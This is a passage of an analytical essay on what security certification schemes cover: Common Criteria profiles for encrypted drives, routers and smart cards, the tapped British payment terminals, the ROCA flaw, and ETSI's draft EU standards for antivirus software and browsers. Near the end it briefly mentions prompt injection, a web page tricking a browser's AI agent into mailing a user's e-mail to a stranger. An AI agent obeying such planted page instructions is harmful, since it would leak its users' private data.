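It is unclear whether any of the broken drives had been certified under the profile. The MX100 went on sale in 2014, before the community finished version 1.0, though Crucial could have had it evaluated later. CERT Coordination Center's *Self-encrypting hard drives do not adequately protect data* (2018) collects the manufacturers' responses. Only Seagate, whose drives Meijer and van Gastel had not examined, mentions a Common Criteria certificate. In a May 2019 statement, Seagate said that independent laboratories had certified its drives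 against the encryption engine profile and FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic modules. It claimed that these certifications addressed the weaknesses in the study, including the missing link between password and key and access through debugging ports. The statement is some evidence that the profile has the right requirements, but it comes from the vendor and does not separate what each certification covered.

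The study therefore cannot show that certification failed, but we can still use it to test the profile's scope by asking whether the profile would have required a laboratory to reject these drives.

The answer is probably yes for the basic defect in the MX100. The profile requires a chain of keys from the user's secret to the data, and the vendor must describe to evaluators how it manages those keys. A drive that retrieves the key without using the password breaks that chain. Crucial's engineers had also left in diagnostic commands that let a computer write to any part of the MX100's memory, which is close to the listed threat of altering firmware by command.

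It is less clear whether the profile covers the researchers' methods. The community says the product need not resist someone with a stolen drive "who can introduce malicious code or exploitable hardware components" into it. Read literally, this excludes the rewritten chip used to open the MX300, and perhaps the debugging device too. A laboratory that read it this way could decide not to try either technique. That matters less if the laboratory checks the keys properly. If a drive cannot obtain its key without the password, a thief who rewrites the firmware of a locked drive still has no key. The MX300 would be the harder drive for evaluators to test, because its design looked right and the fault appeared only in what the drive stored during set-up.

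The profile may also have improved the industry's own testing. Most of the drives followed Opal, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Meijer and van Gastel noted that the compliance tests for Opal check only whether a drive responds correctly to commands. They do not check how it protects the key. StorageNewsletter's *Storage Certification Program and Releases Storage Test Cases Spec* reports that the group's certification programme combines such tests with a security evaluation based on version 2.0 of the encryption engine profile.

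### Routers and firewalls

The *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* (ND iTC, 2025), written by the network device community, covers equipment that helps run a network, including routers, switches, firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) gateways. It applies to physical devices and to virtual ones that run inside a larger computer, but not to phones, workstations or networking software that runs as an ordinary application. The profile is meant to ensure that a device will "behave well" on the network and do no harm.

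The network device profile lists eight threats, most of which concern remote administration. An attacker may pose as an administrator, exploit weak cryptography, intercept management traffic that lacks a standard secure protocol, or exploit weak authentication at either end of a connection. The attacker may also supply a corrupted update, change the device undetected, steal or replace its stored credentials, or exploit a security function that has failed.

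Testing within this scope is detailed. Under the supporting document from ND iTC (2025), a product fails if evaluators cannot successfully complete even one required activity, apart from rare exceptions that the national certification body must approve. When a device rejects a digital certificate, its log must include the specific reason, such as an expired date, and not just a message that "something is wrong with the certificate".

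The profile makes twelve assumptions. Seven apply to every device, one applies to products made of several connected parts, and four apply to virtual devices.

The network device profile does not cover intrusion detection, virus scanning, or traffic that only passes through a device on its way elsewhere, so it leaves out part of what firewalls are best known for. If a firewall is certified against the base profile alone, evaluators have confirmed that administrators can manage it securely but have not tested how well it blocks hostile traffic. Separate modules cover such functions, and a buyer has to check whether the certificate includes the right one.

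The profile also assumes that the device and the data on it have sufficient physical protection, and it does not require tamper resistance. This assumption is reasonable for a router in a locked data centre but less convincing for one under a shop counter or in a branch office cupboard. A certificate covers both installations on the same terms.

The profile assumes that administrators are trained, follow the instructions and have no malicious intent. Some version of this assumption is hard to avoid, since somebody must have the power to configure a router. But the profile also assumes that administrators choose strong passwords, install updates regularly and keep their private keys on computers that protect them, which well-meaning people often fail to do.

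A news report of a successful attack on a certified device may not include the details needed to tell whether the profile has a gap or the evaluators made a mistake. The table sorts some common attacks.

| Attack | Treatment in the profile | If it succeeds on a certified device |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets past the login for remote management | Listed threat | Inside the scope but missed |
| An outsider guesses an administrator's password | Shared: the device must limit repeated guesses, and the administrator must choose well | Depends on which of them failed |
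| An intruder extracts a private key from the device | Listed threat | Inside the scope but missed |
| An intruder steals the administrator's private key from a laptop | Assumption that the laptop protects it | Outside the scope |
| The device accepts a forged update | Listed threat | Inside the scope but missed |
| An attacker uses a flaw for which the administrator has not installed the available fix | Assumption of regular updates | Outside the scope |
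| Somebody opens the case and copies the data | Assumption of physical protection | Outside the scope |
| A dishonest administrator disables the security functions | Assumption of trusted administrators | Outside the scope |
| A spy reads traffic elsewhere on the network after it has passed through the device | Assumption about passing traffic | Outside the scope |

An attacker who steals an administrator's key can do the same damage whether the key came from the router or from a laptop, but the product failed only in the first case. In the second, it worked as certified. The profile offers some help even then, because it requires the device to record administrators' actions and be able to send the records to another machine, though someone still has to read them.

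A flaw can also move out of scope over time. Suppose a vendor's login page contains an unknown flaw. An attacker who exploits it has carried out a listed threat, and the laboratory missed the flaw. Once the vendor publishes a fix, the profile assumes that administrators install it, so anyone later attacked through the same flaw was using the device without the fix and therefore outside its certified conditions. If the vendor has stopped supporting the product and publishes no fix, administrators can satisfy the assumption without doing anything.

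The Canadian warning of July 2026 about a certified Cisco router therefore does not alone show that the certificate was too narrow or that the laboratory was careless. One would need to know how an attacker could reach the flaw and whether the certified configuration was vulnerable. Laboratories will miss some flaws, and the network device profile requires only the lowest of the standard's five grades of vulnerability analysis, which is a limited search even within the listed threats.

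### Matching certificates with known vulnerabilities

A single case is weak evidence of whether certification works in general. *sec-certs* (2023) attempts to study this across all Common Criteria certificates. It describes software that reads the public certification documents and matches the products to entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws. The paper notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities even in products certified at high assurance levels, such as smart card chips, and says that this calls the purpose of certification into question.

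They had to automate the work because the certification documents have no common structure and often leave it unclear how certified products are related. When a flaw appears in one product, its users may not know which other certificates the flaw affects. The software matches products to flaws with an unsupervised method, meaning it learns without correct answers prepared by people. This lets it cover every certificate, but some matches are likely to be wrong.

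Even if every vulnerability were matched to the right certificate, the totals would not show whether profiles leave out the wrong threats. A count of vulnerabilities per certificate includes flaws in features that the laboratory never examined and flaws that an attacker can use only by violating an assumption. It also depends on how much attention a product gets. Security researchers spend more time on a popular router than on an obscure one and will find more flaws in it, whatever the quality of the two evaluations. To judge the profiles' scope, somebody would have to sort each flaw as in the table above, which requires reading the security target. The paper's case studies, which trace individual vulnerabilities through certified products, may be more useful for this purpose than the totals.

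### How slowly the profiles change

Attackers' methods change after a community publishes a profile, so the community has to maintain it. An interpretation team can rule on what an unclear requirement means. The community can collect such rulings and corrections in an errata version, which replaces the previous text immediately. For larger changes, it drafts a new version and asks for public comments.

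Corrections arrive fairly often, but major versions can take many years.

| Profile | Major versions | Smaller revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Network devices | 1.0 in February 2015, 2.0 in May 2017, 3.0 in April 2023, 4.0 in November 2025 | Errata in March 2018, 2.1 in September 2018, 2.2 in December 2019, errata in March 2020 and December 2023 |
| Drive encryption (engine) | 1.0 in January 2015, 2.0 in September 2016, 3.0 in March 2026 | 1.5 in September 2015, errata in February 2019 |
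| Application software | 1.0 in April 2022, 2.0 in draft in May 2026 | None listed |

Both of the older communities started quickly. Each went from a first draft to version 1.0 in about six months, against more than five years from problem definition to final text for USB drives. The network device community has since kept up a steadier pace than the drive encryption community, which took nine and a half years to get from version 2.0 to version 3.0. (The dates are not always easy to establish. In the companion volume on passwords and tokens, FDE iTC dates version 2.0 to March 2024, but Common Criteria lists an errata edition of that version from February 2019.)

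Much of the recent work concerned cryptography and format. In November 2025, the drive encryption community invited comments on version 3.0 and gave reviewers three weeks to respond. The announcement on the Common Criteria news page listed the move to the 2022 edition of the standard, newer algorithms, a shared specification for cryptographic requirements, a new file format and clarifications. The community also highlighted two changes in testing, but the announcement mentioned no change to the threats or assumptions. The Development Board had published the cryptographic specification only in February 2025, so part of the delay may have been outside the community's control.

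Slow revision matters more because, since June 2019, a certificate has stayed on the recognition arrangement's main list for five years before moving to an archive. A drive certified in early 2019 could have spent its whole time on the list with version 2.0 of the profile unchanged except for the errata. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped issuing certificates in 2019, it cited weak demand and argued that good security also depends on other things, including "agility of response to threats". It said it would keep helping to write collaborative profiles.

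The application software community has had the most trouble. It published a draft problem definition for comment in April 2017 and version 1.0 five years later. By late 2025, version 1.0 still had no certification report, so it was outside mutual recognition. The draft of version 2.0, AppSW-iTC's *Collaborative Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025), is based on the American scheme's own profile instead of the earlier collaborative text. The new drive encryption profile also uses the American scheme's file format, and it defines a testing laboratory as one that the American scheme has approved. Borrowing a format need not change what a profile covers, but the application software community took over a finished American profile. It therefore started from one government's threat scope, which other countries can influence only by asking for changes.

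That scope is broad in some ways. The profile applies to office software, PDF readers, phone apps and programs that run in the cloud. It lists four threats: an attacker on the network who interferes with the application, one who listens in, one who acts through other software on the same machine, and one who gets physical access to stored data. This is a considerable advance on the 1999 profile behind the Windows 2000 certificate, which assumed that every connected system was under the same management.

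The three assumptions concern the platform, the administrator and the user. The profile assumes that administrators are careful, but only that users are not hostile or wilfully negligent. It also lets the application rely on a trustworthy operating system, so the local attacker in the list of threats has only "unprivileged software" to work with, and malware that has taken control of the operating system is out of scope.

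## Smart cards and payment terminals: two industries that shared a list of attacks

The profiles for drives and network devices rely on someone keeping attackers away from the hardware, at least some of the time. Smart card chip makers cannot rely on this, because anyone can buy or steal a card and take it apart. The European chip industry wrote a profile for that situation, and a standing group of vendors, laboratories and government schemes keeps a list of attacks that evaluators must consider. Britain's payment terminal industry also had a Common Criteria profile, which required terminals to resist devices that record PINs. In 2008, researchers showed they could record PINs on an approved terminal with a bent paperclip.

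### What four chip makers agreed to resist

The current chip profile is the *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, 2025). Eurosmart, the European association for the digital security industry, sponsored it, and BSI (2026) certified it. Companies that make such chips wrote it, rather than an international technical community, so it is not a collaborative profile in the recognition arrangement's sense.

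The profile covers the chip inside passports, bank cards and login tokens, and any software the chip maker supplies. Once a card is in use, its issuer normally cannot control where it is or who handles it. The chip must therefore resist attackers with high attack potential, the top grade on the smart card scale, whereas the USB profile requires resistance only to the lowest grade.

The chip makers list seven threats. An attacker may measure a chip's power consumption or emissions to work out a key, or disturb the chip so that it leaks more than usual. An attacker may also probe the circuits, rewire them, or cause errors with heat, light or voltage spikes. The last two threats are misuse of test functions left over from the factory and prediction of the chip's random numbers.

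The chip profile makes only two assumptions. One is that the companies that package and personalise the card protect the chip until it reaches its user. The other is that the card's software handles keys and personal data properly, which matters because a chip cannot stop its own software from giving a key away. A laboratory can later evaluate the chip and software together, using a report from the laboratory that evaluated the chip. If the card maker has the finished product certified, an evaluator checks what the chip makers assumed. By contrast, nobody checks the drive encryption profile's assumption that owners will stay beside a laptop until its memory is blank.

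The base profile requires the chip to supply only one service, random number generation. Encryption belongs to one of five optional packages, so a buyer has to check the certificate for it. A vendor may add other services but must then list any threats that go with them.

The previous version dates from January 2014. Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025) gave the public 12 days to comment on the new version and described that version's purpose as compliance with the 2022 edition of Common Criteria. Twelve years is even longer than the drive encryption community took between its last two major versions. The delay probably does less harm here, because the profile names only broad kinds of attack. A separate document lists the particular attacks, and experts can update it without revising the profile.

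### How a new attack becomes compulsory

That document grew out of an informal group of chip and card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Merle writes in *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the group wanted laboratories to interpret the standard in the same way and produce results that buyers could compare. The group is now the JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup, or JHAS. Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* calls it "industry-led", and its director works for STMicroelectronics, one of the chip makers behind the profile.

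The general Common Criteria method gave evaluators too little guidance for this work. *Workshop on Physical Attacks*, the introduction to a 2012 workshop at the smart card research conference CARDIS, notes that under this method it was unclear whether laboratories were trying attacks close to the state of the art. Slides from CARDIS (2012) describe two remedies: a catalogue of attack methods, and a process for laboratories to qualify for the field and then keep their knowledge current.

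ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, now publishes the open part of the catalogue in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The document outlines each type of attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and sample scores. Some secrecy makes sense for instructions on extracting keys from bank cards, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the list is complete.

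When a laboratory discovers a new attack, experts from the vendors, laboratories and certification bodies can add it to the catalogue. A group of national authorities then endorses the revised document, and the European Commission lists it in a regulation. For the first EU edition, these last two stages took from June 2023 to January 2024. Once the attack is in the catalogue, every laboratory that evaluates a smart card has to consider it. The laboratory need not carry out every attack, but it must agree its selection with the certification body. ENISA treats the catalogue as a minimum and encourages laboratories and manufacturers to look for other attacks.

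When a laboratory finds an attack that works, it scores the attack's difficulty. It awards points for finding and demonstrating the attack, then adds further points for repeating it on another card. The scoring assumes the worst case, in which whoever finds the attack gives other criminals full instructions. A presentation on the Common Criteria website works through an example in which an attacker uses probes to read signals inside a chip.

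| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Below expert: 2 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | Knowledge of commands: 2 | 0 |
| Number of chips needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | Not required: 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

The attack scores 23 points. On the current scale, a chip resists attackers with high potential only if every successful attack scores at least 31, so this chip would fail under the chip makers' profile. Its designers would have to make probing harder, for example by covering the circuits with an active shield. The vendor may challenge the laboratory's score, but the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

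An attack's score falls as the attack becomes familiar. At first, the time and expertise that went into inventing it count towards the score. The certification bodies later set a date after which that time and expertise no longer count. For example, an attack that took an expert two months to invent might score 33 at first, but 27 once a trained technician can set it up in a few days. A new chip with the same weakness would then fail. Chips that passed earlier keep their certificates unless a certification body decides to review them.

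The method was designed around hardware and does not transfer easily to other products. In May 2026 GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, was using the smart card scores while looking for a way to rate attacks on software. Software evaluators have limited time to examine large amounts of code and long lists of known vulnerabilities.

### Why European states kept recognising high levels

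Under the recognition arrangement, countries outside Europe recognise a chip certificate only up to level 2. European states recognise higher levels under a separate agreement, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS).

Accepting a foreign certificate at a high level requires more trust, because the result depends heavily on how skilled and persistent the laboratory's testers were in attacking the product. The European states therefore defined "technical domains", fields in which they agree on what the attacks are and how to score them. Laboratories working in these domains must show that they can carry out the attacks. Government bodies from five European countries, including France and Germany, contributed to an earlier edition of the scoring method, Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013). They could accept one another's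 results partly because they had jointly written the rules for the hardest part of the evaluation.

They also had products that needed high assurance. ENISA's *Cybersecurity Certification* (2020) credits Common Criteria with making passports, bank cards and lorry tachographs more secure. The CARDIS workshop described smart cards as one of the standard's most successful applications. Both judgements come from people involved in the system, and neither includes a comparison with uncertified cards.

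The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) has since put this system into law as the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. A vendor may still write its own security target, but a product can normally receive the two most demanding grades of vulnerability analysis only if it belongs to a technical domain or falls under a listed profile. A smart card vendor seeking those grades therefore cannot avoid the shared list of attacks by writing its own scope. A laboratory that wants to set the list aside must justify this to a national authority and wait for approval.

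Vendors cannot certify their own products under the EUCC, and a certificate normally lasts no more than five years. The certification body can order a new evaluation, suspend the certificate or withdraw it, and the vendor must then stop advertising the product as certified.

### Two payment terminals and a paperclip

A payment terminal reads a customer's card and accepts the PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. At the time, the terminal sent the PIN to the card unencrypted, and the card supplied a copy of the data on its magnetic strip. A criminal who recorded both could make a fake card with the same strip data and use it to withdraw money from a cash machine that did not check the chip.

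The Ingenico terminal had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment's wall and touched the line that carried the data. They drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the Dione and inserted a needle. With practice, they could attach the tap in minutes. For a BBC programme, they tapped a terminal in a London shop and recorded a journalist's PIN and card details without setting off the tamper detection.

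Both terminals had protection in other places. The Ingenico had switches to detect an opened case and a mesh of sensors to detect drilling. Both models protected the cryptographic keys of banks and merchants fairly well. Somebody who had helped design a closely related product told the researchers that the individual parts met or exceeded good industry practice, but that nobody had explained to the designers how their parts fitted into the security of the whole system.

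This was a listed threat. Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. A terminal could pass if, for example, inserting a PIN-recording device would take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a protection profile from APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile required terminals to resist "any PIN tapping device".

Drimer and colleagues thought these requirements were unrealistic. They described, but did not build, a thin circuit that a criminal could slide into the card slot, and doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could resist it. Better cards would have let the terminal encrypt the PIN, although the researchers found that an attacker could sometimes switch this encryption off. They estimated that the banks saved about $1 a card across 70 million accounts by choosing cards that did not support it. The profile then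 required the terminal to make up for the cheaper card. Listing the threat did not help cardholders, because the terminal did not counter it.

The researchers sent a draft to the companies and authorities in November 2007. Visa did not acknowledge it, Ingenico did not answer the researchers' questions, and Verifone, which had acquired the Dione business, referred them to the other bodies. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and refused to withdraw the terminals. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the few compromises in Britain were soon discovered. APACS may have been right about what criminals preferred, but its own protection profile required terminals to resist tapping even if criminals had easier methods.

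GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for the national scheme, replied that a licensed laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico, but no certification body had supervised the work. APACS itself had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report, and would not name the laboratory. GCHQ said it would object if somebody falsely called a product "Common Criteria Certified", but not if they called it "Common Criteria Evaluated". Few shopkeepers would know the difference between the two terms. The researchers wanted certification bodies to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark so that they could stop such claims.

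### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

The study also blamed the way vendors commission evaluations. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) develops this argument by going back to a 1970 report for the US Defense Department, which recommended that evaluators work for the authority responsible for the computer system. The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself. Vendors who choose and pay their own laboratory will tend to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, so a strict laboratory risks losing customers.

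The national scheme reviews each laboratory's report and can revoke the licence of a laboratory that repeatedly does poor work. GCHQ told the terminal researchers that this involvement counters any race to the bottom. Murdoch and colleagues acknowledge this safeguard but know of no laboratory that has lost its licence, and report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. Drimer and colleagues suspect that agencies avoid revoking licences because it would damage confidence in the system or drive evaluation work abroad.

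The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Laboratories have their own reasons to complain about cheaper competitors, and the absence of revocations could mean that serious failures are rare. The Ingenico case shows what can happen when a vendor-paid evaluation has no public supervisor. We can't use it to judge how well supervision works, because the government review that was supposed to restrain the laboratory never took place.

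Smart card vendors also pay their laboratories, so payment alone cannot explain why the terminal evaluation went so badly. But smart card laboratories have less freedom to be lenient. They must consider the attacks in the catalogue and agree their tests with the certification body, which can overrule their scores. ENISA also expects about three person-months of testing on a new chip, and a laboratory that plans much less has to explain why. A laboratory can still test half-heartedly, but it would find it harder to overlook an entire type of attack.

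Drimer and colleagues proposed paying independent researchers to check the laboratories' work. Anyone who found a vulnerability in a certified product would receive $10,000 if the product was certified at level EAL3, or $100,000 at EAL4. The certification bodies, which supervise the laboratories, would pay these rewards, so they would lose money when a laboratory was careless.

### ROCA: a failure inside the scope

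Some certified products fail because the evaluation did not cover the part that had the flaw. The IBM 4758, a device banks use to store keys, had the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard and several layers of protection against physical tampering. The evaluation did not cover the banking software that was meant to stop any one person from obtaining the most sensitive keys. Murdoch and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit a flaw in this software to extract the keys without having to defeat the tamper protection.

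The ROCA flaw is harder to excuse, because it was in a part of the product that evaluators had certified. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., October 2017) described the flaw. It affected RSA, an encryption method in which each user has a private key and a matching public one. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out the two primes. Infineon supplied a software library that its chips could use to generate these primes. To save time, the library produced only primes with a particular mathematical structure, which left far fewer possibilities than there should have been.

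An attacker who had only the public key could therefore calculate the private one. The researchers estimated that this would take one processor core up to about 141 years for a 2048-bit key, a common length, but an attacker could divide the work among many rented computers. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 760,000 national identity cards.

The flaw was arguably in scope, although Common Criteria does not cover the mathematical quality of encryption algorithms and leaves that to each scheme. RSA itself was sound, and the weakness came from Infineon's own shortcut. The current chip profile also includes the correct operation of a chip's security services among the things that evaluation should protect. On this reading, the laboratories and certification bodies missed a flaw they should have found.

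The catalogue may not have helped them much. Most of its attacks involve measuring, disturbing or opening a chip, while an attacker using ROCA does not need the card. The 2025 edition has a heading for attacks on random number generators but none for weak keys made from good random numbers. A shared list makes laboratories less likely to omit a known attack, but it can also focus everyone's attention on the same kinds of attack. Nemec and colleagues found the weakness from outside, by studying the keys that the chips produced.

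### Losses, new attacks and the power to revoke

Banks and governments buy smart cards in large numbers and have to deal with the consequences when a chip fails, as Estonia did, so they have reason to want demanding evaluations. Merchants bought terminals from a list that the banks had approved, but the PINs at risk belonged to customers, whom banks routinely accused of negligence or even complicity when fraud occurred. The two terminals reflected this division, protecting the banks' and merchants' secrets better than the customers'. The contrast between the industries is not complete, since banks that saved money on cheaper cards also left cardholders exposed.

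The industries also differed in how they used knowledge of new attacks. An earlier survey of payment terminals had identified the types of weakness that the Cambridge researchers later exploited. Ingenico engineers had helped with the survey, yet Ingenico's terminal still had the flaws. No group like JHAS seems to have turned the survey's findings into tests for the next evaluation. A chip maker that learns of an attack has some reason to bring it to JHAS, because its competitors' chips will then face the same test. Outsiders who wanted to test terminals had little help, and merchants who assisted them feared retaliation from their banks. The Cambridge researchers described their 2008 study as the first open evaluation of any of the more than 200 terminal types on sale in Europe.

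Europe has since applied parts of the smart card approach more widely. ENISA's 2020 draft included a separate scoring method for "hardware devices with security boxes", which include payment terminals.

When the terminal study appeared, only APACS could withdraw its approval of the Ingenico terminal, and it declined. APACS represented the banks, which had supplied many of the terminals to merchants. The laboratory's licence was the responsibility of a certification body that APACS would not identify and that, as far as the researchers knew, had never heard of the evaluation. Under the EUCC, a named certification body can withdraw a chip's certificate, although the scheme is too new to show how willing these bodies will be to do so against a major vendor.

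## Browsers and antivirus software under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor can usually avoid Common Criteria by not selling to customers who ask for it. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, is much harder to avoid because it covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Its "essential requirements" include secure default settings, security updates and protection from unauthorised access, but the wording is so general that a browser maker could reasonably be unsure what it has to build. Technical standards for each type of product are supposed to make this clear. Much like a protection profile, each standard sets out which threats a maker has to deal with, and under the Act that choice of threats has legal consequences.

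### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission asks Europe's three official standards bodies to write these documents, which EU law calls harmonised standards. One of them, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is responsible for the standards on browsers and antivirus software. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the law presumes that a product following the standard meets the essential requirements that the standard covers.

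Makers do not have to use the standards. Sorena's *Harmonised standards and common specifications*, a compliance firm's guide, says that a maker who does not use them must show by other technical means that its product complies, and document how. The Act classes browsers and antivirus software as "important" products, so their makers may assess the products themselves if they fully apply a cited standard, but must normally pay for an outside assessment if they do not.

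The presumption of conformity applies only within the standard's scope, so a maker loses it if the standard excludes its kind of product. If the standard covers the product but leaves out a threat, the maker keeps the presumption without having to counter that threat. The Act still requires makers to assess their own risks, but a maker that has followed the standard has little reason to look for risks it leaves out.

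Makers have had to report under the Act since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The core product requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The supporting standards are arriving close to that deadline. The Commission requested them in February 2025 and wanted the product-specific ones by 30 October 2026. The first standard, which sets out general principles, was published on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 standards are in preparation.

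In August 2026, ETSI announced that 17 product-specific draft standards were under public enquiry. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* listed closing dates from mid-September to mid-November, with final versions expected by December. An independent guide, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), reported on 17 August that the Commission had not yet cited any standard under the Act, so none gave a presumption of conformity.

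### Five use cases for antivirus software

The July draft for antivirus software, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), lists 23 threats. Several, such as a faulty update that stops the computer from starting, involve no attacker. A table links each threat to the factors that make it more likely or more damaging, and to the numbered requirements meant to counter it.

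Five use cases were then scored for risk, and each was assigned to one of three security profiles. The profiles are cumulative, so High includes everything in Medium and Minimal.

| Use case | Risk score | Security profile |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner built into another application, such as a chat program | 1.0 | Minimal |
| Home, small office or mobile device | 1.78 | Medium |
| Corporate network | 2.17 | High |
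| Data centre or other hardened environment | 2.78 | High |
| Essential services, or people whom states target | 3.0 | High |

ETSI rounded the scores up, so an ordinary office gets the same profile as a power station. Medium is also fairly demanding. For example, it includes protection against rollback to an old version, which the USB community made optional.

The Minimal profile is harder to defend. A full antivirus product must examine suspicious files in an isolated environment, so that a malicious file cannot take over the scanner and then the computer. The Minimal profile exempts a scanner built into a chat program, although such a scanner is meant to open files from strangers. The profile presumes that the scanner's surroundings are trusted, and the chat program may have its own safeguards. Still, the exemption mainly suits application makers who want to add a small scanner without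 building an isolated environment for it.

The vendor declares which use case applies to its product. ETSI puts "dissidents or people targeted by state actors" in the highest use case, but a dissident may well buy a product sold for home use. The declared use case is supposed to reflect reasonably foreseeable use, which should stop vendors from choosing an absurdly narrow one but probably won't make them declare the highest use case for every home product.

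### Antivirus software that need not find viruses

The largest exclusion is malware detection, which ETSI considers "only to the extent that" it affects matters such as the product's own exposure to attack. An antivirus program could therefore meet the standard while missing most viruses, as long as the program itself was hard to attack.

The list of threats includes malware designed to avoid detection. But the requirements that ETSI sets against it include protecting the antivirus program from tampering, checking that updates are genuine and controlling access to a web console. None of these makes the program better at recognising malware. Listing the threat does not ensure that products counter it, as with PIN tapping on British payment terminals.

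ETSI has a reasonable case for excluding detection. The Act is about whether products are secure, and malware changes so quickly that any fixed detection test would soon be out of date. But the exclusion suits every vendor, especially those with poor detection, and a buyer who learns that an antivirus program complies with EU cybersecurity law could easily assume that it works.

Another exclusion covers the vendor's laboratory. ETSI includes remote services that the product needs to function, but not the "general analysis and signature creation framework", where staff decide which files count as malware. If an intruder or a dishonest employee there marks a harmless file as malicious, customers' computers will receive an authentic instruction to block it. ETSI lists this threat and requires products to check that such data is authentic, but that check does not help when the data comes from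 the vendor. A separate requirement to release updates in stages, and reverse them if something breaks, should limit the damage. Because of the exclusion, vendors avoid having outsiders examine their most sensitive internal systems, and customers have to trust those systems without evidence.

### Browsers and the threats their makers may accept

The August draft of ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026) has three use cases: a consumer browser, a browser managed by an employer or institution, and a browser embedded in another application. The draft specifies which products each requirement applies to, such as browsers that support extensions, instead of using graded profiles.

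The browser document assumes that web content is hostile, the network is untrustworthy and the surrounding computer may be partly compromised. These conditions are tougher than those in the drive encryption profile, which assumes a computer free of malware. The browser document treats physical access as a matter of the conditions in which people use the browser, and does not require the browser to guarantee protection against it.

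The draft lists 13 threats and describes who might address each one, for instance browser makers or the authors of web standards. Unlike the antivirus table, this one does not link threats to numbered requirements. A maker decides whether to eliminate each threat, reduce it, transfer it to something else such as the operating system, or accept it. For every threat that it does not eliminate, it then calculates:

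Risk = average likelihood score × average impact score

A threat's score is its average likelihood multiplied by its average impact. Each average combines eight factors, mostly rated from 1 to 9, so the maximum score is 81. The highest-scoring threat sets the risk level for the whole browser. In ETSI's worked example, a failure to keep websites separate from one another scores 53.6, which counts as high. The threat of an attacker taking over the operating system has a likelihood of 5.5 and an impact of 8.5, for a score of about 46.8. That counts as medium, and the example marks the threat as "accepted".

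A browser can do little once an attacker controls the operating system, so accepting this threat is sensible. The scoring method is more questionable because four of its eight impact factors concern business impact, including lost profit and damage to reputation. A flaw that badly harms users but does the company little harm will therefore score lower than one that badly harms both.

The example also treats attacks on network traffic as an acceptable risk, even though the draft has binding requirements for encrypted connections. This looks like a drafting mistake. The risk analysis is only guidance, so a maker could not use it to avoid a binding requirement. For risks that the binding requirements don't cover, the maker derives its own acceptable level of risk from the browser's purpose and conditions of use. That level must be consistent with the Act, but the maker has more freedom than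 a vendor under exact conformance.

### Browsers with AI agents

The Commission's legal description of browsers includes those "with AI agent integration". ETSI quotes this description but excludes such browsers from the standard. The question had come up in March at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards. W3C's *Web and CRA minutes* (2026) record a participant asking whether the browser definition covered "agentic things".

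Despite this exclusion, a company that sells a browser with an agent must still meet the Act's essential requirements. It cannot rely on this standard to show that it does, and will normally need an outside assessment. If it adds an agent to its main browser, the entire product falls outside the standard. The draft's list of definitions doesn't include AI agents, so companies may argue about which features count.

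Excluding browsers with agents from the standard helps makers of other browsers, who get a standard sooner, and the drafters, who had a deadline and would otherwise have had to analyse a new kind of product. It is inconvenient for companies that sell agents. Users are better off with the exclusion than with a standard that covered browsers with agents but ignored threats such as a web page that tricks the agent into sending a user's e-mail to a stranger.

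### The annex that disappeared

In an early ETSI drafting template, authors were to list their assumptions about attackers, with samples such as "Not being attacked by a state actor". The template also had an annex for risks that the requirements do not treat, with suggestions for dealing with them. Both summer drafts mark this annex as void.

Without the annex, a buyer has to piece together the exclusions from the scope, the description of the product's context and, for browsers, a worked example that may contain mistakes. The drive encryption community did better by naming its main exclusions in its introductory text. Restoring the annex would take little work, since the drafters must already have discussed most of what belongs in it, though vendors might be reluctant to publish a list of attacks their products need not resist.

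### Who writes the standards and who can refuse them

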